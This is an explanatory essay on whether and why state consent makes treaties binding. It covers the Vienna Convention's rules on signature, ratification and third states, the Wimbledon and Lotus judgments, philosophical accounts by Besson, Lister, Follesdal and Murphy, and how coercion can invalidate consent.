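# Consent as the Basis of Treaty Obligation, and What It Means for States That Do Not Sign

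## How treaties are made and whom they bind

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. It has the same legal force whether it is called a convention, covenant, protocol or pact. There is no world legislature, so states make most of the law between them by agreeing to it. The usual explanation of why a treaty binds a state is that the state consented to it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, described consent, alongside sovereignty, as "the very basis of international law". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* quotes this phrase in order to dispute it.

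The idea that consent binds states to treaties is modelled on private contracts. Besson's *Consenting to International Law* traces the analogy to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when lawyers thought of states as persons free to bind themselves by exchanging promises. One difficulty with the analogy is that courts do not enforce a contract to commit a crime, so agreement alone may not be enough to make a treaty binding either. Another is that treaties also affect states and people who did not agree to them, such as the parties' neighbours or the inhabitants of a territory that changes hands. Some drafts of an agreement to restrict advanced AI go further and provide for action against states that do not join.

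The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 27 January 1980, sets out the rules for making treaties. The United Nations counts 119 parties to it, out of nearly 200 states. Lawyers nonetheless apply most of its rules to all states, because much of the text records what states already accepted as law. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, argues that state consent has a "quasi-constitutional status" in international law and that the Convention cements that status.

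### From draft to treaty in force

Suppose thirty states negotiate a treaty to end the manufacture of a poisonous industrial chemical. Each party must close its plants within five years, destroy its stocks and admit inspectors. State A signs and ratifies the treaty, while State B signs but never ratifies it. State C, which has the largest plants, neither joins the negotiations nor signs.

Negotiators first settle the wording. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, every state that took part must agree to the text, unless they meet at an international conference, where two thirds of those present and voting can adopt it. In practice, Pavel notes, negotiators of multilateral treaties typically proceed by consensus. Adoption fixes the wording, but the only clauses that bind states at this stage are procedural ones, on matters such as signature and entry into force. Each state can still decide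 whether to join, however it voted.

Consent to be bound is a separate act. Under Article 11, a state can express it by signature, an exchange of documents, ratification, acceptance, approval, accession, or any other agreed means. Signature alone is enough under Article 12 if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states intend it. Pavel's remark that signatures "are not legally binding" therefore fits the large multilateral treaties she is discussing, but not every treaty. The chemical treaty requires ratification, so Article 14 applies, and A and B have not yet consented to be bound when they sign.

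Under the Vienna Convention, ratification is an international act. A parliamentary vote, which newspapers often call ratification, is only a domestic step towards it. A state's consent takes effect when its government deposits a formal document with the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty's papers. The interval between signature and ratification gives domestic politicians a second chance to refuse. The United States helped to negotiate the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, and signed but did not ratify it. Pavel suggests that one reason for such outcomes is that the officials who negotiate a treaty may understand the national interest differently from the politicians who must ratify it, who in the United States are the president and the Senate.

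Even A's ratification does not bring the treaty into force. Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force when its text provides or, if the text does not specify, once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. The chemical treaty needs ten ratifications, and A's is the fourth. Until the tenth, A is a "contracting State", which has consented to a treaty not yet in force. It then becomes a party.

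### What A, B and C owe

Article 26, headed *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept), requires A to carry out the treaty in good faith. A cannot use its own laws as an excuse, so if a domestic statute bars foreign inspectors from its factories, A is in breach until it changes the statute or finds another way to let them in.

B owes much less. Under Article 18, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. B may keep its plants running and turn inspectors away, but it probably may not sell its whole stock abroad so that it has nothing left to destroy. The article does not list forbidden acts, so B and the parties could disagree over whether building a new plant would count. A had the same duty between its ratification and the treaty's entry into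 force, provided that entry into force was not unduly delayed.

C owes nothing under the treaty. Under Article 34, as Pavel quotes it, a treaty cannot create "either obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". C may keep making the chemical, subject to its other treaties and to general international law. By the same rule, C cannot demand the parties' inspection reports or any benefit they reserve for one another. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, which Craven cites in *The Ends of Consent*, the International Court reasoned that a state that had not ratified a convention, though it could have, could not claim rights under it merely by declaring itself willing to be bound. Article 34 has exceptions, and some treaty rules apply to non-parties in other ways.

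The Vienna Convention defines a "third State" as any state that is not a party. B signed the treaty but is not a party, so it is also a third state, and Article 34 protects it as it protects C. B's modest duty under Article 18 comes from the general law of treaties, which imposes it on states that sign. The treaty's clauses on plants and inspectors do not apply to B.

"Non-signatory" is therefore a poor name for a state outside a treaty. Suppose State D never signed but joined three years later by accession, the usual route for latecomers, which Article 15 allows where the treaty or the parties permit it. D is a non-signatory but has the same obligations as A. B signed but is not a party, and neither is a state that signed, ratified and later withdrew. When people discuss what a treaty means for states that "do not sign", the legal question is nearly always about non-parties.

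Two other kinds of rule can apply to all four states whatever they sign. One is customary international law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as law. To identify a customary rule, a court looks for both the practice and its acceptance as law (*opinio juris*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the International Court of Justice regularly identifies customary rules without specific evidence that the states concerned consented.

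*Jus cogens* is the small class of norms, including the bans on genocide and slavery, from which no state may depart. States cannot agree to exempt each other from these norms, and a treaty that conflicts with one is void.

### Validity, moral obligation and legitimacy

Calling a treaty "binding" can mean several things. A lawyer may mean that the treaty is valid: the right officials concluded it in the right way, and nothing such as coercion or fraud spoiled the consent. A moral philosopher may mean that a party ought to do what it agreed to do. Someone concerned with legitimacy may mean that a rule or institution the treaty creates has the moral standing to direct the people and states it addresses.

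A treaty can bind a state even if its people never agreed to it. Suppose an upstream and a downstream state conclude a treaty that lets a joint commission decide how much river water each may draw. The upstream government holds no elections and ratified the treaty without telling the farmers in the valley. The treaty is still valid, and the ratification commits the upstream state as any other government's would. According to Craven, international law has mostly remained outwardly neutral about how states arrange their politics at home.

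In a dry summer the commission orders the upstream state to release water to a city that built its supply around the treaty. The treaty is valid, and there is a strong case that the state also has a moral obligation to comply, because people arranged their lives around its promise and will go thirsty otherwise. The commission's legitimacy is weak, because it is much more doubtful that it has any standing to command the farmers, who had no say in creating it and cannot remove its members.

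If the commission ordered the upstream state the following year to release so much water that the valley lost its own drinking water, the treaty would be as valid as before, but the moral case for performing it would largely disappear. Governments can also have moral obligations without a treaty. If the two governments had only exchanged public pledges, expressly without legal force, to warn each other of floods, an upstream government that saw a flood coming and kept quiet would still wrong the people below the dam, though it would breach no treaty.

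Consent may bear on whether a treaty applies to a state, whether the state ought to perform it, and whether the institutions under the treaty deserve obedience, but it would have to play a different role in each. A state's ratification may settle the first question and leave the other two open. Besson reports that recent scholarship has mostly stopped treating consent as the test of legal validity or as the ground of legitimacy, even though lawyers still generally describe international obligations as "based" on it, a wording that does not distinguish these questions.

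### The *Wimbledon* and the *Lotus*

The classic statements of the consent view come from two 1920s judgments of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. Both cases arose from incidents involving ships.

The first is the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). The *Wimbledon* was an English steamship chartered by a French company, carrying 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores to the Polish naval base at Danzig. On 21 March 1921 the director of traffic at Germany's Kiel Canal refused to let it through. Germany had been neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and its neutrality orders forbade the transit of arms to either side. But Article 380 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. The *Wimbledon*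 waited eleven days and then went round by the Danish straits. Britain, France, Italy and Japan brought the case.

Germany argued in part that a state's rights as a neutral were an essential part of its sovereignty, which it could not sign away in advance. The majority rejected this. They reasoned that a treaty restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but that making such a commitment is itself a use of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty." They accepted that a clause limiting sovereignty should be read narrowly when its meaning is in doubt, but they found the meaning clear in this case and ordered Germany to pay 140,749 francs and 35 centimes. Three judges dissented.

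Germany had accepted the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power, but the judges wrote of the "contractual obligations which she entered into at Versailles" and did not ask how freely she had done so. The judgment is good authority that a state can bind itself even on matters close to the core of its sovereignty, but it does not help determine what makes an agreement genuine.

The *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927, did not depend on a promise of that kind. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* ran into the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, cutting it in two and killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France and Turkey agreed to ask the Permanent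 Court whether the prosecution broke international law.

France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule giving it jurisdiction, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Court agreed with Turkey, reasoning that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will", which states express in conventions or in generally accepted usages. It concluded that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* records that the judges split six to six and that the President's vote decided the case in Turkey's favor.

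The freedom in *Lotus* is mainly a freedom to legislate and hold trials at home, though later readers often take the passage as permission for states to do as they like. In the next paragraph of the judgment, the judges wrote that the "first and foremost" restriction on a state is that it may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless some rule allows it.

Craven reads the two cases together as depicting states that begin free and limit themselves through each treaty they make. He also sees a problem with this view, because rules that no single state chose already determine who may consent, by what steps, and when pressure invalidates the result. In some cases, such as a new state's succession to its predecessor's treaties, the law does not even require consent. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had been blunter in 1961. He suspected that the theory that states impose all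 their obligations on themselves owed "too much" to "abstract dogma".

### Two claims about consent

The consent view contains two claims, and a person can accept either one without the other.

One claim is that consent is **sufficient**, meaning that a state that has validly consented to a treaty in force has an obligation to perform it, whatever the treaty requires. The *Wimbledon* judgment gives some support to this claim, which can be tested on state A. The claim is too broad in law, because a treaty that conflicts with *jus cogens* binds nobody. It is more contentious as a moral claim, because it implies that A has at least some obligation to perform even a treaty that requires it to do serious wrong.

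The other is that consent is **necessary**, meaning that a state has no obligation under a treaty unless it has consented. The *Lotus* passage and Article 34 tend to support this claim, and C is the test case. A defender can make the claim true by definition by saying that whatever C owes without consent is not, strictly, a *treaty* obligation, but this does not settle the practical dispute. If custom or morality requires C to stop making the chemical anyway, it makes little difference to C that the duty has another name, and A will still want to know whether it may do anything about C's plants.

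## Why consent might create an obligation

Both claims assume that a state's consent can create an obligation, and it is not obvious how. When State A ratifies the chemical treaty, an official deposits a document, and A's government is then supposed to have a new reason to close its plants. A already had reasons to stop making a poison, but ratification should add a *content-independent* reason, one that A would have whether the treaty set the deadline at five years or seven. Lefkowitz (2023), in *State Consent and the Legitimacy of International Law*, observes that state consent has played a growing part in explanations of why international law gives states reasons to act, and that some theorists think nothing else can explain it.

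### A treaty as a promise

The most familiar answer is that a state that ratifies a treaty makes a promise.

1. Anyone who validly promises to do something has an obligation to the promisee to do it.
2. A state that consents to be bound by a treaty promises the other parties that it will perform.
3. States are capable of making promises.
4. So a state that has consented to a treaty has an obligation to the other parties to perform it.

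The argument fits the structure of treaties well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises classes promissory obligations as "special" because a person owes them only to those who received the promise, whereas everyone owes everyone the duty not to harm. Treaty obligations are special in the same way. State A owes the closure of its plants to the other parties, and State C, which stayed out, has no standing under the treaty to complain if A is late.

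The promissory argument also explains why a state cannot escape a treaty by changing its mind. The French international lawyer Alain Pellet, in *Consenting Is Not Willing*, argues that consent accounts only for a state's entry into a treaty and cannot explain why the treaty still binds a state that no longer wants to perform. His examples include Germany in the *Wimbledon* case and Venezuela, which had agreed to let the United Nations Secretary-General choose how to settle its dispute with Guyana. Fifty-four years later, Venezuela protested loudly when the International Court of Justice found that this agreement gave the Court jurisdiction. Pellet concludes that *pacta sunt servanda* is the opposite of voluntarism, the theory that law rests on the will of states. His examples defeat any theory that makes a state's obligations depend on what it currently wants. They do little damage to the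 promissory argument, because the purpose of a promise is to bind someone who may later prefer not to perform.

Promising itself raises a deeper puzzle. Riley (2021) remarks in *The Ethics of Treaties* that it is unclear how anyone can create a reason for action merely by communicating an intention to create one. Calling treaties promises extends this puzzle to states without solving it.

Another claim is that states can make promises at all. *Moral Agents and Legal Persons* distinguishes two theories of why a state can bear responsibility. On the agential theory, common among philosophers, states are moral agents much as people are. A state can deliberate through its institutions, record its decisions and act on them for decades, and perhaps promising requires nothing more. On the functional theory, which prevails among international lawyers, a state is a legal person that acts only through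 individuals, roughly as a company signs a lease when its director does.

Either theory can make sense of A's ratification, but the functional theory raises the question of whom the official commits. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, finds it curious that international lawyers have not discussed whether the collective structure of states undermines the analogy between a consenting state and a consenting individual. Follesdal, in *Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority of Customary International Law*, points out that if citizens promise through officials who speak for them, there is no explanation of how authoritarian governments can commit anyone, since nothing ties those governments' decisions to what their citizens prefer. Yet there seem to be good reasons to hold such governments to treaties on piracy or climate change.

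Defenders of the consent view have a stronger argument if they say that the state promises as an institution. A later government of the same state then inherits the promise, as a company's new directors inherit its leases. But this argument more easily shows that the treaty binds the state's ministries and treasury than that it binds its people. For example, farmers in an upstream valley whose government ratified a river treaty without telling them have not promised anything, so defenders need a further argument to show that the farmers should bear the treaty's burdens.

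### Self-government and the equality of peoples

Another argument starts from those people. In its simple form it holds that a people should govern itself, so no rule should bind it without its agreement. Besson rejects this version because democracies do not work that way at home. A citizen who voted against a tax must still pay it. Majority voting, on her account, treats citizens as equals under conditions of *reasonable disagreement*, in which people who reason competently and in good faith still reach different conclusions. If self-determination were the point, laws would need unanimity. She builds her own argument on equality:

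1. People are entitled to an equal voice in making the law that applies to them.
2. There is no global democracy to give them that voice, and the conditions for one do not yet exist, because people across the world do not have equal and interdependent stakes in common decisions.
3. States are still the main institutions through which large populations can hold power to account.
4. The best available way to give people an equal voice in international law is therefore to treat their democratic states as equals.
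5. Requiring each state's consent treats them as equals, and it lets small and weak states resist the large ones.
6. So when a democratic state refuses its consent to a rule, the rule lacks the moral authority over that state that it would otherwise have.

Besson describes democratic consent as an exception to the authority of international law, so that authority must have another source. If A ratifies the chemical treaty, it confirms an authority that the treaty already has on other grounds. If A is a democracy and declines, it is exempt, though Besson does not let democracies refuse absolute human rights duties such as the ban on torture. Her argument therefore supports the claim that consent is necessary but gives almost no support to the claim that it is sufficient.

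The fourth step is the most open to doubt. A state of half a million people has the same right to refuse as a state of a billion, so equality between states gives individuals very unequal voices. Besson concedes that equality between states and equality between individuals do not convert into each other, but defends the equality of states as the best protection for domestic democracy so far. In a later article, *Law Beyond the State* (2017), she acknowledges that consent also encourages vetoes more than deliberation, and that governments often negotiate without much control from their parliaments. She proposes more proportional representation in international courts and assemblies, more deliberation across borders, and parliamentary votes on negotiating mandates as well as on finished treaties. These reforms would make the equal-voice argument more convincing, but until states adopt them,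 consent protects an equal voice only roughly.

Besson thinks the hardest problem is how to treat undemocratic states. Extending the exception to them lets autocrats obstruct rules that democratic peoples want, but withholding it deprives the populations of these states of a protection that other populations have. She confines the exception to democracies, so if C is a dictatorship, its refusal to join the chemical treaty carries no moral weight. Follesdal disagrees, because the inhabitants of an authoritarian state also have reason to avoid domination by other states. He has a point, because although a dictator's veto is poor protection, the foreign governments it keeps out would not answer to those inhabitants either. Besson can reply that her argument rests on equal voice, which a dictator does not give anyone. But her fifth step also relies on the value of resisting powerful states, and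 that value does not depend on how a weak state governs itself.

### Locke between states

John Locke held in the seventeenth century that political authority, unlike a parent's authority over a child, needs the consent of those subject to it. The best-known objections come from David Hume, and Dietrich (2014) addresses them in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority* while defending a Lockean view. Hume thought that hardly anyone had ever agreed to be governed. He wrote that inferring a poor man's consent from his staying in his country is like inferring a passenger's consent to the captain's rule when the passenger was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

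Lister (2011), in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, argues that actual consent can do between states what it cannot plausibly do within them. Spelled out, a Lockean argument of this kind runs as follows:

1. The actual consent of those subject to an authority can make that authority legitimate.
2. Within a state, this seldom happens, because most people never consent and cannot realistically refuse.
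3. Cooperation between states is different, in ways that make actual consent both possible and appropriate.
4. So actual consent can make much of international law legitimate.

Consent is possible between states because there are few of them, they have foreign ministries and legal advisers, and they give their consent in writing. They also refuse in practice, as the United States did with the Rome Statute. Liam Murphy, a legal philosopher who rejects consent as the basis of a duty to obey international law, accepts in *Law Beyond the State* (2017) that "most states have in fact consented to most of international law" (quoted in Besson).

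The claim that consent is also appropriate needs more defence. People who live in one territory cannot avoid each other, so they need common rules on violence and property whether or not everyone consents. States can more often cooperate in groups that leave some states out. Thirty states can close their chemical plants and inspect one another without C, even if the result is worse than it would be if C joined.

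How far this holds depends on the subject. Lister himself makes an exception for *jus cogens* norms, narrowly understood. On his view, the ban on genocide can be enforced without the consent of the state concerned. Van Rooyen similarly suggests in *The Legitimacy of International Law* that consent may be necessary for the law of "cooperation" to be legitimate, but not for the law of "coexistence". The chemical treaty could fall into either category. If the poison stays in C's soil, the treaty looks like a joint project that C may decline. If the wind carries it into A's fields, C's refusal looks more like a claim to keep harming its neighbours, and the analogy with a free person who declines to join an association is much weaker.

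Lister's version of the argument also differs from Locke's in that states, rather than individuals, consent. An unelected government's ratification may give that government a good reason to comply, but it is no more evidence that its subjects consent than staying on the ship is evidence that Hume's passenger does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hobbes tried to derive the duty to keep agreements from the social contract itself, while Locke assumed that duty independently and argued that political arrangements are agreements of the kind it covers. The Lockean argument for international law also assumes a duty to keep agreements.

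### Why consent cannot be the ultimate ground

The judges in the *Lotus* case wrote that the rules binding states come from their own free will. If that is true of every rule, it has to be true of the rule that consent binds. The British international lawyer J. L. Brierly and, later, H. L. A. Hart argued that it cannot be. Applied to A, their objection goes like this:

1. Suppose that every obligation a state has comes from its own consent.
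2. Then A must perform the chemical treaty because A consented to it.
3. A's consent has this effect only if there is a rule that states must perform the treaties they consent to. Without such a rule, the ratification is only a signed document.
4. By the supposition, that rule binds A only if A consented to it.
5. But A's consent to the rule binds A only if some rule already gives that consent its force. If it is the same rule, the explanation is circular. If it is another rule, A must have consented to that one too, and the question comes back.
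6. So either A has no obligations at all, or at least one rule binds A without its consent.

Follesdal gives two reasons why the obligation to keep treaties cannot rest on Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, in which states expressly agreed to *pacta sunt servanda*. Many states have never joined the Convention, and treaties bind them too. And ratifying the Convention could create an obligation only if ratification already had the power to create one.

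Tacit consent is no better as a basis for obligation. Writers since Francisco Suárez in the early seventeenth century have argued that states accept basic rules silently, through their conduct. Even if that is true, some rule must make silent acceptance binding. Follesdal adds that tacit consent is hard to distinguish from mere acquiescence, or from the submission of a state whose only alternative is destruction.

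The same difficulty affects the rules on who may consent and how. Craven noted that no single state chose these rules. Follesdal argues that they help make up the practice of consenting, so they cannot easily get their force from that practice. They also have to apply to new states from the start. If they applied only among states that had accepted them, a government would have to find out which rules of signature its neighbour recognised before it could rely on the neighbour's signature.

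Defenders of consent might rightly reply that every theory, including their critics', rests on some principle that it cannot justify further. But consent theorists cannot treat a principle of obligation as basic, as most other theorists can, because they claim that no obligation exists without consent.

The regress arises in both law and morality, and each needs its own answer. Hart's legal answer, as Besson reports it, was that *pacta sunt servanda* is a rule of customary international law. If he is right, this explains why lawyers count a ratified treaty as law, but it takes a moral principle to explain why A's government ought to do what the law requires.

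The argument therefore refutes the idea that consent is the ultimate ground of obligation. It leaves open that consent *triggers* an obligation under a rule with some other ground. A signature on a deed transfers a house only because property law gives signatures that effect, and the signature still matters even though the buyer never consented to property law. In the same way, a rule that nobody chose can impose the chemical treaty's obligations on A, which ratified it, and not on C.

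The regress objection is compatible with a strict consent theory of ordinary obligations. Besson quotes Murphy's view that voluntarism about "the very sources of international law is incoherent", because no state consented to the principle that treaties are law. But Murphy regards it as "perfectly coherent" to say that, given those sources, states never have legal obligations without their consent. There could be a single rule that states did not choose, with everything else depending on their choices. Murphy thinks this is false of international law today, but he has to show it by examining how the law works, because the regress alone does not settle the question.

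### What might give consent its force

If a deeper principle makes consent count, its content matters a good deal, because different principles hold states to different things.

**Reliance and expectation.** Follesdal draws on Hart, Neil MacCormick and T. M. Scanlon to propose a "principle of non-manipulation": people should not frustrate expectations about their own conduct that they have deliberately created in others. When A ratifies, it invites the other parties to rely on it, and they close their plants because they expect A to close its own. If A then keeps producing and takes over their customers, it has used their trust against them. This objection does not depend on whether A has a mind. The principle also covers authoritarian states, since other governments can rely on a dictatorship's ratification as much as on a democracy's.

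Follesdal prefers this to a principle of fair play, which forbids free riding on other people's compliance. Under fair play, A would owe nothing until it had benefited from others keeping their agreements, and it seems wrong for A's obligation to begin only then. The International Court of Justice used an idea similar to Follesdal's in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases. It considered whether West Germany had presented itself as accepting a convention it had not ratified, and so led Denmark and the Netherlands to rely on its acceptance. The court found no evidence that West Germany had done so.

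Reliance does not easily explain why a treaty binds in its early days. Suppose A ratifies a treaty on Monday and repudiates it on Tuesday, before any party has changed its plans. A seems to have broken its word, but it is hard to say whose expectations it has exploited. The explanation also risks being circular. The other parties trust A's ratification largely because they think it obliges A to perform, so their trust can hardly be the whole reason A is obliged. And since public pledges create expectations too, reliance alone cannot explain why a treaty should bind more firmly than a pledge. Follesdal replies that formal consent is an unusually precise signal, which lets a state convey exactly what it undertakes and under what conditions it may be excused.

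**The value of being able to bind oneself.** The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued instead that people can create obligations by promising because it is desirable for them to have this ability, as Ronquist describes his view in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*. For states, according to Follesdal, the ability gives some control over the future, because a government that can credibly bind itself can obtain concessions that others would not make for a mere statement of intent. It also makes states' behaviour more predictable, protects them from having others decide for them, and expresses their equal status.

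This easily explains why A's repudiation on Tuesday broke an obligation even though nobody had yet relied on it. A used a power that is worth having only if using it binds at once. It also suggests why the power should have limits, since a government gains nothing worthwhile from being able to bind itself at gunpoint or through another state's fraud. Ronquist agrees with Raz that people could not create obligations at will unless doing so were in some sense valuable, but is less satisfied with that value as an explanation of why they can. The worry is natural, because being able to cure diseases by wishing would also be valuable, yet nobody can do it. Raz's defenders have to show that moral powers differ from medical ones, and that the value of having a moral power can help bring it into existence.

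Raz's general theory of authority, the "service conception", gives consent a much smaller part. On this view, an authority is legitimate when its subjects comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by acting on their own judgment. Such directives give subjects *exclusionary* reasons, which are reasons to set aside some of their own calculations and do as the authority directs. For example, a driver who does not know a mountain road does better to obey the speed limit than to estimate a safe speed at each bend.

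Besson adapts this to international law. States often have a duty to act together but reasonably disagree about how. The states in the chemical treaty all have reason to end the poisoning, but one prefers a quick ban, another a slow one, and each has experts to support it. If every government followed its own timetable, nobody could tell a slow closure from a broken commitment, and each would have an excuse to wait for the others. A common five-year deadline serves them better, even if another deadline would have been slightly better still. Consent plays a modest role here. When states ratify the treaty, they single out one of the possible timetables as the one to follow.

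On this theory, A should close its plants because the treaty helps it do what it already had reason to do. Besson, following Raz, holds that consent can explain why promises bind but cannot justify the authority of law, since a state can consent to do wrong. At most, consent may add a reason for respect or trust where the law passes an independent test. Whether a treaty binds therefore depends more on its content under this theory than it would if the treaty were a promise. Suppose A ratifies a fishing treaty that turns out to be a mediocre bargain for everyone. A should normally still perform if it made a promise, but if the treaty's authority depends on the service it provides, A's government has to ask whether following it coordinates anything worth coordinating, and the answer may differ from one clause to the next.

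On the service conception, a treaty's authority also depends little on who signed it. C has as much reason to stop the poisoning as A does, so a good common timetable could have authority over C as well. Raz's "independence condition" limits such authority on matters where it is more important for people to make their own decision than to make the best one. Besson introduces her democratic exception here, so she needs the argument from equality as well as the argument from coordination.

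### The exchange between Murphy and Besson

Murphy and Besson agree that consent neither makes international law valid nor grounds its authority. They disagree about how much of international law states have consented to, and about whether consent still has any moral role.

Murphy offers three counterexamples to the factual claim that states have no international obligations without their consent. The first is that customary law binds a new state from its birth. Besson answers that a state can escape a customary rule by objecting to it openly and persistently while it is forming, and that new states may object as well. Murphy doubts that this doctrine is secure. The second is that international organisations make decisions that bind even members who opposed them. Besson traces this power to the founding treaties, which the members accepted. The third is that *jus cogens* norms bind states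 that disagree with them. Besson replies that Article 53 of the Vienna Convention defines such norms by their acceptance among states.

Besson's replies vary in strength. Her reply about organisations shows that consent lies somewhere in the background, but a state that agreed to a voting procedure in 1950 has consented to a particular decision of 2020 only in a weak sense. Her reply about *jus cogens* is weaker, because Article 53 refers to acceptance by the international community of states "as a whole", which, as Follesdal notes, does not mean acceptance by every state. Her statement that states never have international legal obligations without their consent is therefore too strong, unless consent includes much that nobody would call consent in a contract. Murphy admits that the facts were never the most serious weakness of the consent argument.

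Murphy thinks the moral claim is weaker, illustrating this with soft law, meaning agreements that states do not intend as law. These still bind as promises, while treaties bind as law, so the duty to obey the law must have some source besides the promise. He looks for that source in the good that obedience does, and he thinks weak enforcement gives states a more general duty to obey than individuals have under national law. Besson is not persuaded by the last point, since national courts and officials do most of the enforcing of international law. She accepts the argument about soft law but objects that Murphy, having shown that consent cannot ground the duty to obey, gives consent little role beyond helping to secure governments' respect for the law.

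Besson's alternative is the exception. On the promissory argument, C starts with no duty to follow the treaty's timetable, so its refusal changes nothing and needs no justification. On Besson's account, C can have a moral duty to follow a rule that coordinates states on a serious matter before it has accepted or refused the rule. If C is a democracy, its refusal releases it from that duty and therefore needs a justification, which Besson finds in the equal voice of C's people.

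## What makes a state's consent valid

Whichever principle makes consent binding, it applies only if the state really consented. Articles 46 to 52 of the Vienna Convention list the defects in how a treaty was made that can invalidate a state's consent. These rules apply whatever the treaty requires, so even a treaty to share weather data is void if one government obtained it by threatening to bomb the other.

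### President Hácha in Berlin

Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, travelled to Berlin on 14 March 1939 to meet Hitler. Slovakia had declared independence that day, and the first German troops were entering Czech territory. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that Hitler's side told Hácha the army had orders to march and would break any resistance, and that Göring threatened to destroy Prague from the air. Hácha, who was 66 and unwell, collapsed during the night, and Hitler's doctor revived him with an injection. Before dawn he and his foreign minister signed a declaration placing the fate of the Czech people in Hitler's hands. Germany then made Bohemia and Moravia a protectorate.

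The Convention does not govern agreements older than itself, but if its rules had applied, a later Czech government might have begun its challenge to the declaration with Hácha's competence. He signed away his country's independence without a vote in parliament. Under Article 46, a state can rely on a breach of its own rules about who may conclude treaties only if the rule was fundamentally important and the breach was "manifest", meaning obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. A manifest breach is hard to show when a head of state signs, because other governments may assume that heads of state can commit their states. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held Nigeria to a boundary declaration that its head of state had signed in 1975, although Nigeria argued that its constitution had required the approval of the Supreme Military Council. If Hácha's government had secretly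 instructed him to sign nothing, Article 47 would have made the instruction irrelevant unless Germany knew of it beforehand.

Error would not have helped the Czech government either, because Hácha understood what he was signing. Article 48 covers mistakes about a fact that formed an essential basis of a state's consent, as when two states draw their boundary along a river that turns out to run elsewhere. A state cannot use the article if it helped to cause the mistake or had enough warning to notice it. Craven observes that conditions like these separate consent from what a government privately believed, since otherwise any government that regretted a treaty could escape it by claiming to have misunderstood it. Articles 49 and 50, which cover fraud by another negotiating state and its bribery of a representative, would not have applied, because Germany got its signature by open threats.

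Article 51 fits much better. It denies legal effect to a state's consent obtained by acts or threats against its representative, so it would apply if Hácha signed because he feared for his own safety. But the gravest threat that night was to Prague. Article 52 covers threats of that kind. It makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by using force, or threatening to, in a way that the United Nations Charter forbids.

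If the defect falls under Articles 46 to 50, the injured state can choose to keep the treaty, and under Article 45 it loses its right to object if it keeps following the treaty after discovering the defect. But coercion makes a treaty void whatever the injured state does afterwards. This would matter in Hácha's case, because he remained president of the protectorate until 1945, and his acquiescence under occupation is poor evidence that he or his people accepted it.

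### Lawful and unlawful force

Lawyers in 1939 had long accepted that a treaty was void if its negotiator had been personally threatened, but valid if the threat was against his country, even a threat to bomb its capital. Craven gives the explanation of Hersch Lauterpacht, who later proposed the rule that became Article 52. As long as international law permitted war, it had to recognise peace treaties imposed on defeated states, because otherwise those wars could never have legally ended. Once states had outlawed aggressive war, this reason lost most of its force.

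Article 52 still does not void a treaty if the force behind it was lawful, as it is in self-defence or with the authority of the Security Council. A president whose country has started a war and lost it might sign a peace treaty with the victim's bombers overhead. He may be as frightened as Hácha and as unable to refuse, but his signature can bind his state.

Lauterpacht argued that in such cases the authority of the law makes up for the missing consent. The British lawyer Ian Sinclair went further and held that coercion does not, strictly speaking, invalidate consent at all. In his view, the treaty is void as a penalty for the illegal use of force. Craven points out that on either view the test becomes whether the other state acted lawfully, rather than how free the coerced state was.

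There is a good legal reason for this, since wars have to end, but it makes Article 52 a poor guide to whether a state has consented in any ordinary sense. On the moral question, van Rooyen concludes that Germany's consent to the Treaty of Versailles was invalid, because the Allies drafted the terms and Germany signed under threat of invasion. Germany may still have had a moral duty to comply, but only because of what the treaty required.

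A state that alleges coercion also has to prove it. In 1961 Iceland agreed that the International Court could decide disputes over its fishing limits. When West Germany brought such a dispute, Iceland complained that it had made the agreement while the British navy was operating off its coast. The Court replied in 1973 that an accusation this serious needed clear evidence, and Craven notes that the presence of warships alone was not enough.

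### Economic pressure

In the nineteenth century, Western powers obtained *unequal treaties* from China, Japan and other states, which fixed low tariffs and exempted foreigners from local courts. They used warships to secure many of these treaties, but a powerful state can get similar terms by threatening a weaker one's trade or credit. At the Vienna conference, as van Rooyen recounts, nineteen Asian, African and Latin American states proposed an amendment that would have invalidated treaties obtained by economic or political pressure as well as by force.

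Opponents feared that hardly any treaty would be safe. Sinclair, whom Craven quotes, thought the idea would put at risk "any treaty concluded between a developing and a developed country". The conference left Article 52 unchanged and attached a declaration to its Final Act. The declaration condemns pressure "in any form, whether military, political, or economic" that one state uses to coerce another into concluding a treaty. But it is not part of the Convention, and a treaty obtained by economic pressure alone remains valid.

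Lopsided terms do not invalidate a treaty either. Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, applies only when a change radically transforms what a state still has to do. It therefore does not help a state whose treaty has been oppressive in the same way from the start, though some states had hoped to use it to escape unequal treaties.

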